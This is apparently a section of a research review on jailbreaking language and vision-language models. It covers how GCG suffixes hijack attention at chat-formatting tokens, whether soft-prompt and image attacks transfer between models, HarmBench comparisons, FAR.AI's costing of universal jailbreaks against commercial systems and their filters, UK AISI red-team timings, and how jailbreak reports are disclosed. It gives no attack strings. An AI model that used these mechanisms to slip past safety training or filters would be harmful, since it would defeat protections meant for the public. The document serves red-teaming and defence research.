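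| Measure | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal component of the request | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Push by the suffix | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Movement in other directions | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained by the measures | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% | 35% |

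The push was the most consistent predictor. On Qwen, increasing it by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 21, which would raise a 1% chance to about 18%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase would raise a 1% chance to only about 3%. The other two measures were less stable. When Ball and colleagues tested each measure alone, the request's refusal component mattered only on Vicuna, while movement in other directions increased success on all four models.

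Some of the push's predictive power is expected, because the push is measured on the same request and suffix whose outcome it predicts. By the time a model has processed the suffix and is about to comply, its refusal component has probably already dropped. The push therefore describes what happens inside the model during a successful attack, but doesn't explain why those particular tokens made the attack succeed.

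There is much less evidence on transfer between models. Ball and colleagues analyzed only one pair of models, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 followed much the same pattern on Qwen as Qwen's own did. When suffixes from Qwen were tested on Llama 3.2, no measure had a significant effect, probably because too few suffixes worked.

Ball and colleagues also tried to change the attacks' success rate by rewriting each request in ten ways. They compared the change in success rate with the change in the request's refusal component. As they had predicted, the success rate tended to fall when the component grew, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, which account for less than 1% and about 3% of the variation.

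In another test, the researchers changed the GCG search on Llama 3.2 to favor suffixes with a larger push. The success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14% in the best of six settings and fell below the original rate in two others. Favoring movement in other directions raised it from 1.45% to 2.65% at best, but that is an increase from only 29 to 53 successes in 2,000 trials. These results suggest that the measures have some causal effect, although the best of six settings will tend to look better than it is. They didn't test whether the new suffixes worked better on a second model.

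All four models are open, as the method requires, and have at most 13 billion parameters.

### Attention and universal suffixes

Ball and colleagues measured how far a suffix moves the activations. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how it does so. In these models, information passes from one token to later ones only through attention, which gives each token a weighted mix of information from the text so far. In chat models, a few formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply mark the change of speaker. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes act mainly through these formatting tokens.

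In one study, researchers made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and combined each suffix with 741 harmful requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

To locate the mechanism, Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, which then consistently failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped them only occasionally. The researchers also paired failed prompts with successful ones for the same request and copied the attention output at the formatting tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one. Most of the failed prompts then succeeded.

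Suffixes do more than supply the affirmative opening that GCG optimizes for. Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote that opening themselves and then blocked attention to the formatting tokens. For most suffixes, blocking attention still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks.

Ben-Tov and colleagues next measured what share of the attention output at the last formatting token came from the suffix. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, including a handwritten jailbreak, and the harmful request contributed much less than usual. They call this hijacking, and it may explain the push that Ball and colleagues measured. If little information about the harmful request reaches the point where the reply begins, there is less to trigger a refusal.

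Across 350 suffixes, those that hijacked attention more strongly also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). That correlation leaves about 70% of the variation in rank unexplained, and it disappeared in the first and last layers. The correlation persisted when the researchers measured hijacking only on prompts the model had refused, so strong hijacking isn't just a by-product of success.

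Ben-Tov and colleagues found better evidence that hijacking matters by weakening it. They greatly reduced the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the formatting tokens. On a test set of GCG prompts, the success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two tests of ordinary usefulness fell by at most about two percentage points. This defense worked on models from three companies, though all the models are small.

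Ben-Tov and colleagues tested universality within each model, not transfer between models. They made 100 new suffixes each for Qwen and Llama, and found a similar correlation between hijacking and universality on Qwen. This is evidence that GCG exploits the same mechanism in different models, but a suffix that dominates attention in Gemma might still have little effect on Qwen.

Researchers could test this by sending Gemma's suffixes to Qwen and checking whether the ones that hijack Qwen's attention are also the ones that jailbreak it. If blocking the path to the formatting tokens then stopped the transferred suffixes from working, that would show they depend on the same mechanism in both models.

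### Attacks on activations

If models use different coordinates for their activations, an attack on one model's activations should usually fail on another model, while an attack on its input may succeed. Gupta and colleagues first tested this on image classifiers. They trained ten classifiers with the same design and data but different random seeds, then altered either an image's pixels or the activations at an inner layer to try to get a particular wrong label.

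The pixel attacks worked about as often on other classifiers as on those they were made for, or slightly less often. The attacks on activations worked much less often on other classifiers. Some attacks on first-layer activations transferred partially, perhaps because the classifiers' activations hadn't diverged much by that layer. Optimizing against up to seven classifiers at once didn't seem to help.

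For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, sequences of vectors that enter a model where token vectors would go and don't have to correspond to any real text. They optimized soft prompts on eight models and tried each one on other models with the same vector length. The soft prompts rarely made another model's replies more harmful. But their success on the original model varied greatly between runs, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge limits their conclusions.

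Soft prompts transferred between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 models. Many soft prompts worked as well on another of these models as on the one they were made for.

| Similarity of activations | Fine-tuned versions of one Llama | Independently developed models |
|---|---|---|
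| Average cosine similarity | above 0.9 | below 0.05 |
| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | above 0.99 | about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Cosine similarity compares activations number by number, so it is high only if two models use nearly the same coordinates. CKA compares the overall arrangement of the activations and ignores rotations. Some independent models therefore seem to arrange texts in almost the same way while using unrelated coordinates. This resembles the situation in the proof, where attacks on text transfer between models but attacks on activations don't. However, the researchers calculated both measures from only 100 texts, and a high CKA score doesn't guarantee that two models will refuse the same prompts.

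The result also suggests that a fine-tuned model inherits its source model's internal coordinates, as well as its vulnerability to the text jailbreaks that Tan and colleagues studied. The shared coordinates leave the fine-tuned model vulnerable to attacks that would fail on an unrelated model.

### Image jailbreaks that didn't transfer

A vision-language model (VLM) accepts images as well as text. In the most common design, a vision encoder turns the image into a list of features. A small network called a projector converts these into vectors that a language model can process along with the text. All VLMs accept the same pixels, so one might expect image jailbreaks to transfer between models as well as text jailbreaks do.

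Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found that images made to jailbreak one vision-language model (VLM) almost never worked on another, even when the two shared a vision encoder or a language model. They studied more than 40 open VLMs and optimized each image to raise the probability of harmful answers to many requests. An image made on one VLM always jailbroke that model, usually within 500 optimization steps, even if its language model had gone through safety training.

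They then made images using three ensembles of eight VLMs each. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble on new requests, but none of the models outside it. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

This result is a strong reason not to treat success across an ensemble as evidence of a shared weakness. If the image had exploited a weakness common to all eight models, it would probably have worked on at least some others. A 224 by 224 pixel image has about 150,000 adjustable color values, while a typical GCG suffix has 20 tokens, so the image may have room for eight separate attacks, one for each model.

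Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between nearly identical VLMs, which had started from the same parameters and differed only in some extra training data. Claude 3 Opus scored the replies on how harmful and helpful they were. An image made on one of these VLMs raised the score on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for.

Further training also weakened the attack. An image made on a VLM after one pass over its training data raised the score only from about 30% to 40% on the same VLM after three passes. Images failed completely on a VLM that started from the same parameters but was trained in two stages instead of one.

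Larger ensembles helped when every model in them was a close relative of the target. With eight such relatives, the transferred images scored almost as high as possible, except on the two-stage VLM, where they still failed. Schaeffer and colleagues say they mostly failed to find transferable image jailbreaks despite serious efforts, but they don't claim that such jailbreaks are impossible.

### Why shared pixels weren't enough

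Gupta and colleagues think image jailbreaks fail to transfer between VLMs because of the projector. In their view, images affect the language model inside a VLM much as soft prompts do, because they reach it as continuous vectors, and each projector produces different vectors. They compared the projectors' outputs for the same 100 images and found that no two VLMs had similar outputs. When they bypassed the projector and optimized the vectors it would normally produce, the attacks transferred.

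Text attacks also transferred between VLMs from the collection Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. Gupta and colleagues made GCG suffixes on two VLMs at a time and tested them, without an image, on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and seemed to be higher when the VLMs contained the same language model. Sharing a vision encoder made little difference.

These experiments support the explanation, but the explanation stretches the original distinction between attacks on inputs and attacks on activations. All VLMs take pixels as input, so reclassifying image attacks as activation attacks after they fail to transfer risks making the theory fit any result. The proof is better read as showing that transfer requires models to respond similarly to changes in an input, as well as to share it. Two VLMs may describe an ordinary photograph alike and still react differently to an image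 optimized against one of them.

An attack's goal may also affect whether it transfers. A jailbreak image has to produce a particular kind of answer, and Liu and colleagues found that images designed to produce a particular wrong label rarely transferred between different classifiers. Gupta and colleagues' pixel attacks also targeted a particular label and did transfer, but all their classifiers had the same design and training data.

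Some later studies report more success. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a higher average success rate on unseen VLMs than earlier gradient-based attacks achieved. In *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested newer models, including two leading commercial ones. Their method also alters pixels, within a limit meant to make the changes hard to notice. They made the images on Qwen3-VL 8B, an open VLM.

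The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on other models. The comparison method for the two open models is FORCE, an earlier image attack designed to transfer between models. For the commercial models, it is FigStep, which writes the harmful text in the image.

| Target | Plain text request | Comparison method | Zhang and colleagues' images |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | 5.0 | 66.1 | 70.0 |
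| Gemma 3 12B | 5.2 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | – | 17.3 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 19.7 | 47.1 |

These are averages over 13 subject areas, as judged by GPT-6. The areas include financial, legal and health advice, where an answer may do little harm. On GPT-5.6, the images succeeded on about 60% of requests for financial advice and 21% of requests involving illegal activity.

The new images differ from those of 2024 because the search for them used information about the targets. Zhang and colleagues trained small classifiers on each target's replies to predict which images the target would answer and which would produce harmful content. They then used these predictions to guide the search. Such an attack combines a surrogate with black-box access to the target, so its success rate doesn't measure transfer alone.

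The classifiers made a large difference. Without the one that predicted refusals, the success rate fell from 70% to 39% on InternVL and from 79% to 56% on Gemma. Without the one that predicted harmful content, the rates were 55% and 54%. Success on Qwen itself stayed about the same or rose slightly. Each test removed only one classifier, so neither test shows how well the images would work with no information from the targets.

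FORCE may be a more serious challenge to the 2024 findings. Zhang and colleagues say it tries to make images depend less on features peculiar to the source model, and they don't mention training on the targets' replies. It still succeeded on about two-thirds of requests on InternVL and three-quarters on Gemma.

The task may explain part of the difference from 2024. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted each image to work for many requests, while each image in this comparison targeted only one. In a smaller test of universal images, Zhang and colleagues' method succeeded on an average of 34 of 40 new requests with Qwen and 22 with InternVL. A universal image can therefore transfer between at least some current VLMs. Testing the same images on several unrelated VLMs whose replies weren't used in the search would show how much of that success comes from weaknesses the models share.

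## Benchmarks and tests of deployed systems

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because each team chose its own requests, judge and query budget. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine test procedures in earlier papers, and tested 18 attacks on 33 models under the same conditions. They also found that changing the maximum length of the target's reply shifted the measured success rate by up to 30%.

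### The side-by-side test of 2024

HarmBench contains 510 harmful requests, 400 of them in text alone. Its judge for most requests is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B, which agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. The judge counts any clear attempt at the harmful task as a success, even an incompetent one, so that a weak model doesn't look safe because it does the task badly. Mazeika and colleagues averaged success over prompts, so an attack couldn't score higher by trying several prompts and counting a success if any one of them worked.

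The table gives the success rates on 200 short, self-contained requests. The GCG suffixes come from a surrogate ensemble of two Llama 2 and two Vicuna models. PAIR and TAP ran separately on each target. The last column covers prompts that TAP had made on GPT-4.

| Target | Plain request | GCG ensemble suffixes | PAIR | TAP | TAP prompts from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 13.5 | 71.8 | 59.0 | 71.4 | 79.4 |
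| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 15.2 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0 | 78.6 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.4 |
| R2D2 (trained against GCG) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 57.5 | 76.5 | 66.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 35.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 46.7 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.0 | 21.0 | 39.0 | 41.7 | 81.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5 | 15.6 | 35.6 | 39.0 | 32.7 |
| Average of 29 models | 23.9 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 60.0 |

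Across all 400 text requests, the averages were closer together, at 38.8% for the GCG suffixes, 40.7% for PAIR, 45.2% for TAP and 48.3% for the transferred TAP prompts.

Surprisingly, prompts transferred from GPT-4 did better on average than a fresh TAP search on each target, probably because the searches used different judges. Mazeika and colleagues used the open model Mixtral as the judge in the fresh searches to save money, while the search that produced the transferred prompts used GPT-4 as the judge. The paper doesn't specify which version of GPT-4 the transferred prompts came from, so the 81.9% on GPT-4 Turbo may not be transfer at all.

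No attack worked on every model. Mazeika and colleagues also conclude that every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but this doesn't fit their results for Claude 2, on which no attack had a success rate above 5%. The ranking of the attacks varied by model. The GCG suffixes did better than PAIR and TAP on Llama 2 70B, smaller versions of which were in the ensemble, but worse on GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro.

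Training protected R2D2 against GCG but not against TAP. Mazeika and colleagues trained the model to refuse a pool of 180 prompts with suffixes, which they kept improving against it with GCG during training. When they then ran GCG directly on R2D2, the attack succeeded on none of these 200 requests, compared with 90.5% on Zephyr, which has the same base model but no such training. TAP still succeeded on 76.5% of requests, although R2D2 refused nearly all of them when asked plainly. Two models may therefore share the weakness that TAP exploits without sharing the one that GCG exploits.

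Attack success rates varied widely between model families but little within them, and larger models in a family were no harder to break. Mazeika and colleagues infer that training data and methods affect robustness far more than size does. But models in a family with similar rates may still break on different prompts.

HarmBench's requests and judge are still in use, but its rankings cover only models from 2023 and early 2024. Hughes et al. and Feng et al. used the requests in their work on best-of-N, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes HarmBench as a standardized framework. Later comparisons measure different things. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, from a public contest to attack AI agents, ranks models by the share of chats that ended in a successful attack. For the ten most resistant models, that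 share ranged from 1.45% to 3.32%. These rates can't be compared directly with HarmBench's higher ones, because participants could start as many chats as they liked.

### Filters around the model

The developer of a commercial service may check the user's message with an input filter, monitor the model's reasoning, and check the reply with an output filter before the user receives it. It may also close accounts that show suspicious activity. A jailbreak has to get past all the safeguards in use, while a test on an open model usually involves the model alone.

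Filters can make similar models look different. Suppose two identical models each give a harmful answer to a certain kind of prompt 60% of the time, but one sits behind a filter that lets only 5% of those prompts through. The measured rates of harmful answers would be 60% and 3%, and a researcher who didn't know about the filter might conclude that the models had different weaknesses.

In the HarmBench tests, Mazeika and colleagues could not turn off the filters on Claude and Gemini, so they say their results don't directly measure how robust those models are. They believed that the OpenAI models had no such filters. The transferred TAP prompts worked for 82% of requests on GPT-4 Turbo and none on Claude 2, but the test can't show how much of that gap comes from the models rather than the filters.

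### A common pool of techniques on four systems

The most recent large comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards. It tested four flagship systems in June and July 2026 on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

The study assembled a pool of 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. It used 1,000 combinations drawn at random and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester. Each combination was fixed text that could carry any request, so trying it on several systems tested prompt transfer. The study excluded methods that adapt to the target's replies or use its gradients, such as PAIR and GCG.

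Timm and colleagues call a combination universal if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one of the five domains. To save money, they first tried every combination on eight requests per domain. They tried a combination on 24 more only if it worked on at least half of the eight, and on the full set only if it again worked on at least half.

| System | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
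|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

On Grok, 77% of the combinations the expert tester chose were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The tester didn't tailor the combinations to any one system, so general knowledge of what tends to work was enough. This suggests that the models share some weaknesses.

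Timm and colleagues also compared average success rates by domain for the two weaker systems. Random combinations did best in the same domains as expert-chosen ones (rank correlation 0.93). They take this as a sign that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively. But two attacks can both do well in a domain, such as cyber requests, by exploiting different weaknesses.

The judge probably made the counts too low. On 600 replies with human labels, it had a false-positive rate of 2.3% but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If it missed the same share for every combination, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%. Because so many combinations reached 75% on Grok, the judge must have missed a smaller share for the strongest ones, but its errors may still have kept others below 75%.

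### Did the same combinations break both weaker systems?

The 385 combinations that broke Grok and the 231 that broke Gemini come from the same set of 500. They add up to 616, so at least 116 combinations were universal on both systems, though not necessarily in the same domain. This is a clear case of prompts transferring between two companies' systems.

It is weaker evidence that the systems share particular weaknesses. If success on one system were unrelated to success on the other, about 178 combinations (77% of 231) would have worked on both by chance. Timm and colleagues do not report the true overlap, which could be anywhere from 116 to 231. An overlap near 231 would mean that almost every combination that worked on Gemini also worked on Grok, while one near 116 would mean that the systems tended to fail on different combinations.

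The random pool would be a better test, because so few of its combinations worked. By chance alone, about one of the 18 combinations that broke Gemini would also be among the 63 that broke Grok. If 10 were, that would be hard to explain without a common weakness, or at least a few techniques that work on many models.

Timm and colleagues report that some techniques raised the success rate on both systems in every domain, while others helped on only one system or in only some domains. They give three examples of each kind, which establishes that both kinds exist but not how common each is.

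None of the 1,500 combinations was universal on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, not even the 116 or more that broke both of the other systems. That might be because these two systems' models have different weaknesses or because their filters are better. Some combinations may still have worked on some requests, since one that worked on half the requests in a domain would not have counted as universal.

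### What the filters explain

Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and recorded how often the service rejected it before the model wrote anything. The table shows their results averaged over two equal-sized sets of requests.

| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
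| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5's filter rejected every plain request, so these results don't show how the model itself would have answered. GPT-5.6 Sol let through most requests about chemical, radiological and explosive threats, yet no combination was universal there either, so something other than early rejection must have stopped them, such as the model's own training or a check on its reasoning or reply.

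The best evidence that filters matter comes from biology, which can be compared with other domains on the same system. Biology was the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak on Gemini or Grok, and both services rejected most plain biology requests. The same Gemini model had universal jailbreaks in the other four domains, where the service rejected almost nothing. If a jailbreak worked on Gemini for chemical requests but failed for biological ones, the cause would probably be a filter, since the model is the same.

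The judge's errors could explain part of this pattern. The judge missed a third of real jailbreaks in biology, the highest share of any domain, so even a combination that worked on every request would have a measured success rate of about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. Ten expert-chosen combinations still passed the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3. None did on Grok 4.5, although it was about as vulnerable or more so in the other domains.

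### Cost as a measure, and what "none found" means

An attack success rate doesn't show how much work an attack took, so FAR.AI also estimated what an attacker with its tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak. The $58 and $278 figures are the total spending on a system divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found.

A second estimate models an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first reliable one:

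cost ≈ price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates.

The attacker tries eight requests first and continues to the full test of 103 only if at least four work. If a query costs one cent, 10% of combinations pass the first test, and one in 50 is universal, the attacker sends on average 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 queries per combination and tries 50 combinations, at a cost of about $9. Giving every combination the full test would cost about $52. Both the number of combinations to try and the cost are higher when the successful ones are mostly variations on one idea, because they are then harder to find than the same number of unrelated ones.

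By this estimate, a universal jailbreak for a single domain, excluding biology, costs $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini. For cyber requests on Grok, the estimate is $206, but FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, which is probably the simple average for that domain. The announcement also describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but a universal jailbreak had to work in only one domain, and none worked in biology.

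The systems ranked in the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. The amounts assume random search, but an attacker with the tester's knowledge would probably succeed on Grok with the first or second combination. On the other hand, the estimates leave out the cost of building the tools and the risk that the developer notices thousands of harmful requests and closes the account.

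The figure of over $14,000 is a minimum for cases where the search found no working combination. The estimated number of combinations to try would then be infinite, so Timm and colleagues calculated the cost as if three had worked. They chose three because a search expected to find three would still have a 5% chance of finding none. Under this formula, a search twice as long that also found nothing would roughly double the minimum, so the figure mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. It is the same for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and biology on Gemini and Grok, so it can't be used to rank them.

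A different search can succeed where this one failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive, and the essay appeared on August 3, less than a week after FAR.AI's announcement. The essay also reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch over an alleged jailbreak for a narrow set of cyber requests. Timm and colleagues say that adaptive searches can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, but they left such searches out because of the expense.

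### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to break a system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, records vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested and a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to break two models released six months apart.

That month, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said in a FAR.AI talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that finding a universal jailbreak took about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one (Davies, 2025). The institute defines universal jailbreaks as methods that reliably produce accurate harmful information over many exchanges.

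The 10-minute jailbreak was quick because the team used a public attack it already knew. Part of the 40-fold increase in time may therefore come from having to find a new attack instead of reusing an old one. Developers can cause such an increase by blocking known attacks, even if the model is no harder to break with an unfamiliar one. But seven hours is a long time for specialists with their own tools, so the new attack was not easy to find.

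The time also depended on what the team asked for. On one model, the team took about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the gains to targeted investment, such as extra safety training and separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges. FAR.AI's results for biology fit this explanation.

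More capable models were only slightly harder to break in a contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan. Scores on a science test explained about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), a much weaker relationship than the one behind Panfilov and colleagues' forecast for human testers. This suggests that capability alone will not do much to stop people from jailbreaking models. The true effect could be larger, because the models also differed in their safety training.

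In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That is close to the previous year's seven hours, but the two figures may cover different kinds of requests. Davies expects attackers' methods to keep improving along with the defenses, so an hour of his team's time may achieve more each year. If it does, a constant number of hours would mean the defenses are getting stronger.

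### Sharing jailbreak reports between developers

When a tester finds a jailbreak in one company's system, other companies may need to know about it, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that current arrangements often prevent them from finding out. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. It is unclear whether these agreements allow a tester to warn another company with the same problem. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws.

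There are exceptions. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement and explicitly lets testers report the same jailbreak to other companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. FAR.AI sent its full results to developers before publishing a version without the details of the successful jailbreaks.

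Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would assess each report and warn all affected companies at once, with a limited period of secrecy while they fix the problem. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for ordinary software flaws since 1988.

The comparison with software holds only if jailbreaks transfer. When many products contain the same faulty code, the flaw affects all of them in the same way, and the affected products can usually be listed. Companies' language models share no such component, so a report about one shows only that others might be vulnerable. At least 116 combinations worked on both Grok and Gemini, so one company's reports would have been useful to the other. The same reports would have given Anthropic and OpenAI no universal jailbreak of their own systems to fix.

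Sharing jailbreak reports between companies can be worthwhile even if most jailbreaks don't transfer, because testing a known prompt on another system takes far less work than finding a new one. If only one report in ten applied to a second company, that company could still find a serious weakness after ten short tests. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly because developers block them, so they rebuilt the underlying techniques in new wording. A report that describes the technique may therefore help a second company more than one that contains only the original string. A successful best-of-N prompt often fails when it is tried again on the same model, so the useful information for that attack is that repeated random variation works.

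*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives another reason for developers to cooperate, which applies even if jailbreaks don't transfer. An attacker refused by one system can try another, so the least protected of the capable systems limits how much safety the others provide. The report adds that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known type for which other developers already have defenses. If so, Google and SpaceXAI would gain more from copying those defenses than from a list of prompts that work on their systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want companies to share data for training filters, and say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

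Sharing also adds risk, because it gives more people access to a working attack. The danger is greatest when one company fixes the problem quickly and another does not, since the attack may become public before the slower company is ready. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the safety address of the company that is now SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.
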